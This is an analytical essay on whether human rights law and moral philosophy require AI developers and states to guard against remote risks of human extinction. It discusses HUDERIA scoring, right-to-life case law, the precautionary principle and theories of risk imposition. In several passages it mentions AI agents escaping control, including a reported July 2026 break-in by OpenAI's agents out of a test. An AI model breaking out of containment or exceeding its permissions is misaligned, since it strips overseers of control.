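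Many human rights advocates would refuse to set any such exchange rate, and there are serious moral objections to trading deaths against lesser wrongs. But if a developer avoids the question by ranking harms by severity alone, its priorities stay the same even when new evidence lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe by a factor of 10,000.

Under the HUDERIA proposal, extinction gets 4 points for gravity, 2 for the number of people affected and 1 for likelihood, a total of 7 at either probability. The wrongful suspensions get 2 for gravity, because the harm is serious but temporary, 1 for the 20,000 people affected and 4 for near-certainty. They also total 7, and both count as high risks.

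Small changes to the example could break the tie and rank the suspensions above extinction. A sample report by Leslie and colleagues gives discrimination 3 points for gravity, so the suspensions could score 8 if the welfare system made most of its mistakes against one ethnic group. The count of people could have the same effect, because teams are supposed to enter the number of people the whole AI system could affect, even if a particular harm would reach only some of them. If a single widely used model both checked the welfare claims and carried the extinction risk, each harm would get 2 points for people. The suspensions would then total 8, a very high risk, while extinction would remain at 7.

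The difference in scores would matter less in practice than it appears, because the proposal recommends full diligence and extensive consultation for both high and very high risks. When a harm scores high despite being unlikely, the team should also ask experts and affected people to confirm that it is unlikely. The table works reasonably well for flagging either problem, but poorly for deciding which one the engineers should work on first.

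Principle 24 also prioritizes harms that delay would make irremediable. This favors the welfare claimants, because a family that waits two months for its money may lose its home. That is a good reason to correct the errors quickly, but it would not make them more severe than extinction.

### Would any extinction story go to the top?

If low probability cannot reduce the priority of a severe harm, anyone who can describe how a company's product might end humanity can make that scenario a higher priority than every harm the company is actually causing. Someone could imagine a chain of events leading from even an AI photo-editing app to human extinction. If the app's developer ranked harms by severity alone, it would have to work on that scenario before fixing a leak of its users' private pictures. The scenario would also score 7 in the HUDERIA proposal if the app could affect more than a million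 people, unless the developer could claim with certainty that the scenario was false.

According to the United Nations guide, a company should turn to the next most severe harm once it has addressed the worst. But safety work mostly makes extinction less likely rather than less severe, so extinction would stay at the top of the ranking however much work the developer did.

Ranking harms by severity also doesn't help a developer choose between two options that could each lead to extinction. Publishing a model's weights might help terrorists make a pathogen, while keeping them secret might stop outsiders from noticing a flaw before the model escapes control. If both outcomes would kill everyone, the developer has to compare how likely they are.

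This objection is weakened because Principle 24 applies only when a company cannot address all its harms at once. The guide's checklist starts with whether the company can address them in parallel, and a large developer can usually correct a welfare system while other staff test for dangerous capabilities. The company also still has a duty to remedy harm, so it owes the 20,000 claimants a remedy whatever other harms it must address. The ranking matters mainly when both problems need the same scarce resource, such as the few engineers who understand a model well enough to change it.

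A more direct reply is that a company should rank a risk only once someone has shown it to be credible. The principles contain no explicit test of this kind, but the guide supports the idea to some extent. It describes due diligence as what a "reasonable and prudent" company would do in the circumstances, and its discussion of suppliers calls for companies to act on abuses they should reasonably have known about. If a company could not reasonably have foreseen an abuse, outsiders will judge the company by how it responds.

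A credibility test can exclude the photo app without estimating its chance of ending the world. Suppose testers find that a model gives novices correct instructions for making a dangerous virus. A pandemic may still be unlikely, because someone would need the motive, the materials and a laboratory. But there is evidence that the model can provide the instructions, that such viruses spread and that some people want to kill on a large scale. There is no comparable evidence for any of the steps by which the photo app might cause a catastrophe.

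One drawback of the test is that it brings probability back in an all-or-nothing form, since a danger that narrowly passes gets top priority while one that narrowly fails gets no attention. Giving in to the temptation to accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater would also defeat the test's purpose, because extinction scenarios would then need the least evidence of all. It would be better to let severity determine how hard a company looks for evidence, and to hold what it finds to the same standard in every case. This would fit Principle 14, under which the severity of the possible harm helps determine how elaborate a company's procedures should be.

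### Who decides what is credible?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, the company decides, preferably with outside advice. The United Nations guide suggests judging the credibility of an adviser or resource by whether other businesses have used it successfully, whether affected people trust its authors, or whether respected people in the field rely on it. This is sensible advice for a factory dealing with polluted water, but no business has a record of preventing extinction, and respected AI experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible. A developer could assemble a well-qualified panel to support either answer, and it has a commercial reason to prefer the reassuring one.

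The two versions of HUDERIA put the burden of proof on opposite sides. In the proposal by Leslie and colleagues, a team that considers a catastrophe unlikely has to seek confirmation from experts and affected people, so the danger stays on the list while there is doubt. In the version the Council of Europe adopted, a team generally judges probability by the kind, quantity and quality of evidence that the harm is likely. If there is little evidence, the team can call the harm unlikely and stop. This is a weak basis for dismissing a new kind of danger, because at first there will be little evidence whether or not the danger is real. The proposal's burden of proof suits frontier AI better, provided some other test excludes the photo app.

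The UN guide suggests that when people do not trust a company's measurements of environmental damage, both sides agree on an expert they trust or investigate the facts together. An AI developer could similarly reduce its control over the answer by submitting its evidence to a panel that neither it nor its critics had chosen alone. But extinction threatens everyone, and eight billion people cannot agree on an expert, so some public body would have to choose for them. That body would also need a rule for when the panel disagrees, such as treating a danger as credible if a third of the members do. The principles do not supply such a rule, whereas frontier developers' capability thresholds at least specify in advance which AI abilities should trigger action.

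Experts who accept the same evidence may still disagree about how many of the steps leading to extinction need evidence. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is evidence for the early steps, but it did not show that agents could defeat every attempt to stop them, or that they would kill anyone if they could. An expert who wants evidence for every step will conclude that the risk is not yet credible. Another may think evidence for the early steps is enough, since evidence for the last ones might arrive too late to use.

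## Does human rights law protect people from remote and uncertain dangers?

The UN Guiding Principles do not specify how credible a danger must be to be covered, but courts and UN committees have spent decades deciding which dangers the underlying human rights treaties oblige governments to prevent. People who lived beside a rubbish tip full of methane or among buried toxic waste have won their cases, while people who feared a nuclear accident have lost theirs without a full hearing on how dangerous the activity was.

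### What a state owes under the right to life

The right to life prohibits the state from killing people arbitrarily. It also places positive obligations on the state, which require it to protect people from other threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. The main global treaty protecting this right is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the two 1966 covenants on which the UN Guiding Principles rely. The Human Rights Committee, made up of 18 independent experts, monitors the treaty and publishes general comments on what its articles mean. Courts give weight to these comments, but the comments do not bind governments.

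Under the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), a state must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. Foreseeability is a looser standard than imminence, and the Committee set no minimum probability. The protective measures required of a state need only be reasonable and should not impose "disproportionate burdens" on it. States should also, where necessary, have plans for disasters such as earthquakes, radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services.

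The Committee was stricter about weapons. It concluded that states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless their use has been shown to comply with the right to life, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build them.

Its firmest passage concerns weapons of mass destruction. The Committee considers the threat or use of these weapons, especially nuclear ones, incompatible with respect for the right to life, because they kill indiscriminately and can destroy life "on a catastrophic scale". States must not develop, test, stockpile or use them, must destroy the ones they have, and must protect people against accidental use. They must also take all necessary measures to stop the weapons from spreading, including to non-state actors such as terrorist groups. These duties don't depend on how likely a nuclear war is. But the Committee added that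 states owe them "in accordance with their international obligations", so a nuclear power can argue that it owes no more than its arms treaties require.

The duty to keep these weapons from non-state actors applies fairly directly to frontier AI. If a model gives novices working instructions for a biological weapon, a government that lets the developer release it without safeguards is neglecting a threat that the Committee specifically identified. Loss of control fits less well, because developers do not build general-purpose models in order to kill, and an outright ban on a weapon is hard to apply to a product that people also use to write software and help doctors.

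### Nuclear plants and nuclear tests

General comments do not decide cases, and people who complained to international bodies about catastrophic risks in the 1990s had little success. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), ten people who lived within five kilometres of the Mühleberg nuclear power station applied to the European Court of Human Rights. In 1990 the station's operator had asked the Swiss government to extend the plant's licence indefinitely and to allow 10 percent more output. The residents submitted expert opinions and argued that the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects. The government dismissed their objections and extended the licence to the end of 2002, and Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court.

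The residents therefore claimed a right to a court hearing, which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees when someone's civil rights are at stake. Switzerland argued that they were not victims, because the consequences were too remote to affect them personally. The judges unanimously rejected this argument because the Swiss government had accepted the residents' objections as admissible. But they held, by twelve votes to eight, that the right to a hearing did not apply. The residents had to show a direct link between the plant's operating conditions and their physical safety. The majority in *Balmer-Schafroth* held that the residents had not shown that they faced a danger "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

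Judge Pettiti, joined by six colleagues, argued in dissent that even a potential victim is entitled to an independent tribunal. The majority's test seems circular, because the residents needed a court to examine the evidence of defects but were denied one because they had not already proved the danger.

Trechsel (1996) gave a better defence of the result in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel*. He was a member of the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened cases for the Court and had sided with the residents by sixteen votes to twelve. He pointed out that the licence was a matter of national importance and heated public debate. This suggests that a country should decide through politics whether to accept such a risk, rather than have a court decide for everyone at the request of ten neighbours.

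The Court ruled the same way in 2000 in Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland, which concerned another Swiss plant, Beznau II. The applicants lived nearby and had an expert report on its safety. While the case was pending, they asked the Court to stop the plant from restarting after repairs. The judges refused by sixteen votes with one abstention, according to the judgment on Lexploria, a legal database. In their ruling on the case, they applied the Balmer-Schafroth test. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, they found that the applicants had not shown a specific and imminent danger to themselves. The majority also considered the regulation of nuclear power a policy choice for each state's democratic process, a view close to Trechsel's.

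In both judgments, the Court decided only that the residents had no right to a hearing under that part of the Convention. It did not hold that Switzerland had done enough to protect their lives.

In June 1995, President Jacques Chirac announced that France would conduct underground nuclear tests on two atolls in French Polynesia. Three residents of Tahiti, more than 1,000 kilometres away, complained to the Human Rights Committee that the tests violated their rights to life and to private and family life. They feared radioactive contamination and thought further tests might crack the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident.

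The Committee rejected the complaint in *Communication No. 645/1995* (1996), usually known as *Bordes and Temeharo v. France*. Claimants had to show that a state had already harmed their enjoyment of a right or was about to do so. The two remaining claimants had not shown that the nuclear tests posed a real threat to them, so they did not qualify as victims. The Committee noted that scientists disagreed sharply about the risk of a catastrophic accident and said it could not determine who was right. It nevertheless repeated its earlier view that the testing and possession of nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life.

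The third claimant, Noël Narii Tauira, had already brought an unsuccessful complaint in Europe with 18 other Polynesians. The European Commission of Human Rights held that "mere suspicion or conjecture" did not prove a breach and that judging the scientific reports was not its role, as European Voice (1995) reported. Both bodies treated scientific disagreement as a reason not to decide. A claim about extinction from AI would meet the same obstacle, because experts disagree about whether such an extinction is plausible.

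### A methane explosion and toxic waste

Claimants have done much better when the authorities already knew about the hazard. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court held that a state must act if its authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the lives of particular people. The Court later adapted this test to industrial dangers.

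Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with his family in a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported that the tip had nothing in place to prevent a methane explosion. The authorities did not fix the problem, and in April 1993 the methane exploded. The explosion caused a landslide of waste that buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of his close relatives. A Turkish court convicted two mayors of negligence and gave them small, suspended fines.

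In Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), the European Court unanimously found that Turkey had violated the right to life. The authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip, and a system to extract the gas could have helped without excessive cost. The Court also relied on a state's broader duty to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of inherently dangerous activities, and to make those in charge take practical steps to protect people. This duty begins before anyone reports a specific threat.

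The Court went further on scientific uncertainty in Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy (2025). For decades, criminal groups and others had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, that is home to about 2.9 million people. Studies found higher rates of cancer there, but residents could not prove that pollution had caused a particular person's illness. The Court did not require this proof but asked whether there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and held that there was. Because the authorities had long known of the general danger, they had a duty to investigate it and protect people, even though its exact effects on each resident were uncertain.

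The Court unanimously found a violation and gave Italy two years to adopt a strategy for dealing with the pollution, set up independent monitoring and inform the public. But it limited who could sue, rejecting claims from environmental associations and from people who lived outside the municipalities that Italy had officially listed as polluted and so had not shown that they were affected.

Probability alone does not explain why these claimants won and the nuclear claimants lost, because no one had calculated the annual chance of an explosion at the tip. But methane was present there, and experts had warned the authorities about it. In Campania, people were already breathing the smoke. At Mühleberg, the regulator and the residents' experts disagreed about whether the plant was unusually dangerous, and there had been no accident to settle the question.

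A government's duty could therefore become stricter as evidence about AI accumulates. If its own testers reported that a model gave novices working instructions for a virus, and the government did nothing, it would be in much the same position as Turkey after the 1991 report. A report that AI agents had broken out of a test would also make further escapes foreseeable. That would support a duty to require better containment more readily than a duty to stop development.

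Extinction risk also makes it harder to identify a victim. The Swiss government accepted objections from people in the zone nearest Mühleberg but excluded those further away, mainly in Germany and Austria. The European Court set a similar geographical limit in Campania. A risk of extinction covers the whole planet, so a court that looks for a danger specific to the claimant may conclude that no one qualifies.

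### The argument that states must regulate extinction risk

Legal scholars have only recently begun to apply the right to life to AI. Sancin (2024), introducing a symposium on the subject in *Agora*, found no in-depth research on how AI affects that right. The symposium articles covered autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid, space and supply chains, but not extinction.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, made the fullest case that international law already obliges states to regulate that danger. Their argument has six steps:

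1. AI might cause human extinction, and although experts disagree about the probability, they generally accept that it is above zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. This principle belongs to general international law and applies outside environmental protection, including to AI.
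4. It requires states to act, and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies, and human rights bodies now interpret this obligation in a precautionary way, so a threat need not be certain or imminent.
6. States must therefore assess the risk of extinction from AI and regulate the companies that create it.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle creates a duty, citing a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about mining the deep seabed. The tribunal said that a state that sponsors a mining company must take care to prevent damage where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. They also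 quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, who warned that a state that ignores the causes of a threat will act too late to prevent the harm.

Druzin and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on a company having bad intentions or a human causing the deaths. The European Court has applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters, so they reason that it would also cover an AI system that no one controls. The duty also extends beyond a state's borders, as the Human Rights Committee expects states to control companies in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad.

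### Is precaution a general principle of law?

The third step is the least secure. Dozens of states have accepted precaution in treaties on the ozone layer, fish stocks, chemicals and biodiversity, and the European Union also applies it to public health. But a treaty binds only the states that joined it, and only on its own subject. Precaution would bind every state on AI only if it were customary law or a general principle that legal systems widely share. States create customary law by acting consistently in the belief that the law requires it.

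Courts have been reluctant to recognise precaution as a general rule of customary law. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeal body said that the principle had not yet been authoritatively formulated, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised it as a general or customary principle. The 2011 seabed opinion identified only "a trend towards" making it customary law. Druzin and colleagues cite all three in their footnotes, along with the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who concluded that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. They have good evidence that precaution is spreading, but they have not shown that it already binds states on AI.

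Druzin and colleagues also rely mostly on environmental cases to connect precaution to human rights. In Tătar v. Romania (2009), the European Court relied on the Rio Declaration when it found that Romania had failed to assess the dangers of a gold mine and to inform the people living nearby. But the mine had already spilled cyanide, and the Court found a violation of the right to private and family life, not the right to life. General Comment 36 mentions the precautionary approach only in its paragraph on the environment. Druzin and colleagues also cite a climate complaint against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life.

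Their case may be stronger without the third step. General Comment 36 requires states to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, and this duty is not limited to environmental threats. An advocate would need to show only that extinction from AI is reasonably foreseeable. That is still difficult, but warnings from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and from the developers themselves make it harder for a government to claim that the threat was unforeseeable.

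### What does precaution require when experts disagree?

Even if precaution is binding, states have to work out what it requires. The Rio Declaration bars them from using uncertainty as an excuse to postpone "cost-effective measures", but it does not specify what those measures are.

Suppose half the experts put the chance that a new model will kill everyone at 1 percent, and half at one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is either 80 million expected deaths or 800. Requiring developers to report serious incidents could be justified on either estimate. A year's pause that caused 10,000 deaths by delaying a drug would be justified at 1 percent but not at one in ten million. The government could average the estimates, but it would then be relying on a probability, and the precautionary principle is meant for cases where there is no agreed probability.

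A stronger version of the precautionary principle would make the company prove that its product is safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI, since developers hold most of the relevant information, but concede that it lacks enough international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to read precaution as reversing the burden of proof. It is also unclear how a developer could prove that a model has no chance of causing extinction.

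The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong versions of precaution are paralysing because they forbid every option, including regulation. If advanced AI could help stop an engineered pandemic, refusing to build it would also carry a catastrophic risk. Yet Sunstein accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential disasters whose probability no one can estimate. In such cases, he thinks regulators should leave a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest measures that achieve it. This principle supports security rules for model weights much more clearly than it supports a global moratorium.

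Another critic, the law professor John McGinnis, argued in 2022 that governments should wait until they knew more, because AI's benefits were certain and its existential risks were not. In the 1991 climate negotiations, Vanuatu's UN ambassador answered a similar argument for delay by saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Waiting is sensible if the warning signs will arrive while people can still respond, but that was easier to assume in 2022 than after the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

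Disagreement among experts gives a state good reason to investigate a danger and does not weaken its duty to do so. The rulings on the Romanian mine and the Italian waste both treated a failure to assess the danger properly as part of the wrong. For frontier AI, investigating would mean getting access to the models, testing them independently and publishing the results. Existing human rights law therefore supports Volker Türk's September 2026 call for independent verification more firmly than his call for red lines.

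Precaution also protects governments that choose to regulate. In disputes over beef hormones and asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A state that restricted a dangerous model could use this reasoning if a trading partner objected, without having to prove that most AI researchers feared extinction.

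### From the state's duty to the company's responsibility

All these legal duties belong to states, as Druzin and colleagues accept. A government that develops AI itself has a direct duty to respect the right to life, but a private developer has a legal duty to take precautions against extinction only if some government imposes one.

The UN Guiding Principles partly fill this gap, because under them companies should respect the right to life even where the state has failed to regulate. The Human Rights Committee expects states to take account of international standards of corporate responsibility when they control corporate activities that threaten lives abroad. Under Principle 23, companies should also treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate. "Gross human rights abuses" usually means abuses such as genocide,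 slavery and torture, so it is unclear whether the term would cover a catastrophe that a developer caused through carelessness.

A company's responsibility is narrower than a state's duty because it covers only harms in which the company is involved, while a state must protect people from foreseeable threats from any source. For example, a government that learns of an unsafe model must consider acting regardless of who built it, but a rival developer with no connection to the model has no such responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles.

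But the judges used the tests that defeated the nuclear claimants, imminence and victim status, to decide who could bring a claim. Those tests do not narrow what a company should do. A company's responsibility is broad, partly because no court enforces it. Human rights due diligence covers potential harms even if nobody has brought a claim, so a developer could not rely on Balmer-Schafroth to leave extinction out of its assessment.

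Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law because tribunals already exist to hear complaints under it. But these tribunals have the least authority over the two countries that lead in frontier AI. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has not ratified the treaty at all. The European Court of Human Rights has no authority over either country, although it can hear cases against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. A resident of Nairobi who fears a model built in California cannot sue the United States in any international court for failing to regulate it.

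## Does exposing everyone to a small risk violate anyone's rights?

The judges who turned the nuclear claimants away were deciding who could sue, and a person can be wronged without being able to sue. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether imposing a risk on someone can itself wrong them. Someone who drives to the shops slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. If every imposed risk violates a right, driving is wrong, and so is almost everything else people do. But if only actual harm violates rights, a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger does the stranger no wrong when the gun doesn't fire. Few people accept either conclusion. A tiny chance of killing everyone resembles driving in its odds and Russian roulette in its stakes, so it is unclear which of the two a theory of rights should treat it like.

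### Why no probability marks the boundary

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of natural rights and a minimal state, contains the classic statement of the problem. Nozick asked how small the chance of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates rights. He considered a cutoff based on expected harm (size times probability). But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the cutoff could be no higher than a penny's worth of expected harm. If a life is worth more than $10,000, a one-in-a-million chance of death exceeds that cutoff, so the rule would forbid driving.

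Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. In a footnote, he suggested that it might be a mistake to look for a probability threshold. A better theory might sort risky acts by some other consideration, so that it could forbid one act while allowing another with a higher expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of that kind.

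A society could ban a risky act, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. Nozick showed that people could convert either compensation scheme into the other. People paid for bearing a risk could pool the money to compensate the eventual victims. Someone whose estate would receive money if the risk killed him could sell that claim while alive, for up to its expected value.

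Both conversions assume that most people survive. If everyone dies together, the pool has nobody to pay, and nobody would buy a claim that falls due only when the buyer is dead too. Nozick worried about people who impose risks of harm they could not afford to compensate. He hesitated to ban all such acts, because a driver with epilepsy might never hurt anyone and would lose a great deal by giving up his car. But he thought neighbours could stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very risky process without compensating him for lost profits.

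### What a right against risk might protect

In her essay "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that she turns on her stove and, by a freak accident, this kills her neighbour. Thomson held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. The neighbour would then have a complaint about the death even though turning on the stove was not wrong. Critics reply that the two claims cannot both be true, because turning on the stove was how she caused the death. If they are right, a person killed by a permissible risk has suffered a misfortune but has not been wronged, so whether a victim was wronged depends on whether the risk was permissible before the outcome was known.

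Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to keep a right against risk without forbidding ordinary activities. One limits the right to risks above some threshold. The other lets people infringe the right as long as they accept a duty to compensate. Neither reliably protects against a remote chance of extinction, because a threshold high enough to permit ordinary activities may also permit that risk, and no one would be left to compensate if extinction occurred.

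Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks instead to the nature of the risk, considering how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. If someone's toaster starts a fire that kills a neighbour, something must have gone wrong that calls for an explanation. If a revolver with a million chambers fires on the first pull, no such explanation is needed, because the loaded chamber was as likely to come up as any other. Exposing someone to the revolver can therefore violate their rights even if exposing them to an equally probable death from a toaster fire would not. This distinction is close to what Nozick's account lacked, although people will disagree about what counts as normal for a technology with no track record.

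Fairness is another way to separate driving from roulette. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) started from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. An equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage can override it. Driving can pass this test because the pedestrian also rides in buses and may one day need an ambulance. Roulette fails because the stranger gets nothing from it. An ethics committee may apply the same test to a medical trial by asking whether each volunteer's risk is worth it for that volunteer. Standard risk analysis, by contrast, lets large gains to some people outweigh risks to others.

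Nozick had discussed a similar bargain, proposed by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people let one another impose normal risks of death in pursuit of their own ends. He objected that a child killed by such a risk never gets to enjoy her side of the bargain. The same objection applies on a much larger scale to a risk of extinction from AI. A fisherman in Senegal would bear the same risk from a frontier model as the developer's shareholders, but he cannot impose anything comparable on them and may gain little from the model. On Hansson's view, that gives him a complaint even if the risk is very small. The developer could answer it by sharing the benefits and submitting to rules that bind everyone.

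The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can itself be a harm, even if nothing bad results. As Rowe's *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* explains, Oberdiek thinks people need enough safe options from which to plan their lives, and imposing a risk can leave them with fewer. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, was unconvinced that risk "limits" a person's options the way a trap does, especially if she never learns of the risk.

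The trap comparison fits extinction poorly. Traps in one field leave the other fields safe, but a danger to the whole planet is the same whatever a person does. It either removes all her safe options or, if a one-in-a-million risk still counts as safe, removes none. Oberdiek needs a threshold to decide between these, which brings back Nozick's problem.

### Frick's vaccines

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, compares individuals' complaints instead of looking for a line between permissible and impermissible risks. An act is right if the person doing it can justify it to each individual affected. Complaints do not add up across people, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) extends the theory to risk by measuring each person's complaint before anyone knows the outcome.

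*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out the example Frick used. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a separate 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. A third certainly saves 999,000 children but does not work for the other 1,000, whom the doctors can identify.

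Frick would choose the vaccine that gives each child a separate chance. If full health for one child, Ann, scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the paralysing vaccine has an expected value of 8 for her and the risky one 9.99. The same holds for every child, so the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child given what they knew. They could not say this to the 1,000 named children if they chose the vaccine that was useless for them.

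This is the *ex ante* approach. An *ex post* contractualist considers the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. If each child has an independent 0.1 percent chance of dying, it is practically certain that at least one will die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. The *ex post* view therefore favours the paralysing vaccine.

Rüger objects to Frick's *ex ante* view with a hypothetical case. Tests have shown that a vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 children, but a computer fault destroys the hospital's access to the records before anyone reads the names. Each child then faces a 0.1 percent risk as far as anyone knows, so Frick has to allow the vaccine. If the hospital recovers the file, he has to forbid it. Rüger sees no moral difference between the two situations, because the vaccine will fail the same number of children in both. Endörfer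 argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why victims of an accepted risk should be compensated, since on that view the risk was justified to them in advance.

The alternative also has problems. James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma in which considering *ex post* complaints makes most public policy hard to justify, while considering *ex ante* complaints may lead back to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Barbara Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) concludes that everyday risk can be regulated only through trade-offs in which the number of people affected matters.

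### Eight thousand expected deaths, two ways

Suppose one technology gives each of the eight billion people alive a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying this year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all at once.

| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely number of deaths | About 8,000 | None |
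| Chance that someone dies | Practically certain | 1 in a million |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

With separate risks, the death toll would almost always fall between 7,700 and 8,300. With the shared risk, it would be either zero or eight billion. Yet each person faces the same chance of the same death, so a view based only on each person's complaint in advance provides no way to distinguish the two technologies. If the benefits were also the same, Frick's argument would justify both or neither.

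The *ex post* approach does distinguish the two technologies, but surprisingly it favors the one that might end humanity. The separate risks will almost certainly leave someone with a complaint about being killed, while the shared risk will almost certainly leave no one with that complaint. If a contractualist discounts a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, the shared risk is a million times easier to justify. This makes some sense, because the technology with separate risks kills thousands of people every year and the other will probably never kill anyone, but it ignores how many people would die if the shared risk came about.

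Adding up expected deaths does not distinguish the two risks either, since both totals are 8,000. Anyone who thinks the shared risk is worse must care about whether the deaths happen together, or about losses other than the deaths. Regulators show the first concern when they set special limits on accidents that could kill many people at once.

About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, and hospitals and courts would keep running if another 8,000 died. Survivors could investigate, ban the technology and compensate the bereaved. If everyone died, no one could do any of this. The usual reasons for tolerating a risky activity, that people can learn from its failures and pay for them, would no longer apply.

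A living person can include part of this in her own complaint. Dying may be a greater loss to her if her children, her language and her life's work end at the same time. But a shared catastrophe leaves no one to grieve, whereas 8,000 separate deaths would leave many thousands of people grieving, so the catastrophe is not worse on every measure of personal loss.

Effects on the future are harder to frame as any person's complaint. Demographers project that more than ten billion people will be born before the end of this century. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think "the deaths of billions" are not all that would be terrible about extinction.

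### Who is wronged if no one comes after?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raised a difficulty for the claim that we can harm future people, known as the *non-identity problem*. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived at a slightly different time, someone else would have been born. Suppose a government buries toxic waste carelessly because this is cheaper. The money it saves changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, perhaps no one alive would have existed under a careful policy. The waste then leaks and shortens their lives, which are still worth living. The careless policy seems wrong, but it has made none of these people worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

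The people killed in an extinction have an obvious complaint. Future people could also have one if they were born and their lives were shortened, but if extinction prevents their birth, they never exist to have a complaint.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns accepted this consequence in 2017. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argued that only the last two count within contractualism, because only they give someone a complaint. On this view, if everyone freely and contentedly decided not to have children, the end of humanity would wrong no one. A technology that killed everyone would still be gravely wrong, but only because of the harm to people alive at the time.

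Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, replied that under contractualism future people could have a claim to exist. They drew on a later idea of Parfit's, that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for them than never existing. Calling it better, unlike calling it good, requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared, and there would have been no such person. Beard and Kaczmarek do not think the claim to exist need equal an existing person's claim to a benefit. If it had to, a couple who chose to stay childless might wrong a possible child.

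Even if such claims exist, they may be very weak. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that any given future person has only an infinitesimal chance of coming into existence, and so only an infinitesimal claim to help. This is persuasive if we identify a future person by a specific egg and sperm, but less so if we identify them as "whoever is born in Lagos in 2080", because someone almost certainly will be, provided humanity survives.

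### The Maastricht Principles

Lawyers have tried to avoid the puzzle by identifying future rights holders by a description of their group rather than by name. In *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023) set out what they believe people not yet born are owed under international law. Almost sixty experts supported the text, according to GI-ESCR, a human rights organisation. The text is not a treaty, and its drafters describe it as partly a "progressive interpretation" of existing standards.

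*Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites Parfit and argues that people can owe duties to those they cannot identify. They can instead specify a class, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. If it is reasonably foreseeable that those residents will lose fundamental rights unless people today refrain from some conduct, then people today have human rights obligations towards them.

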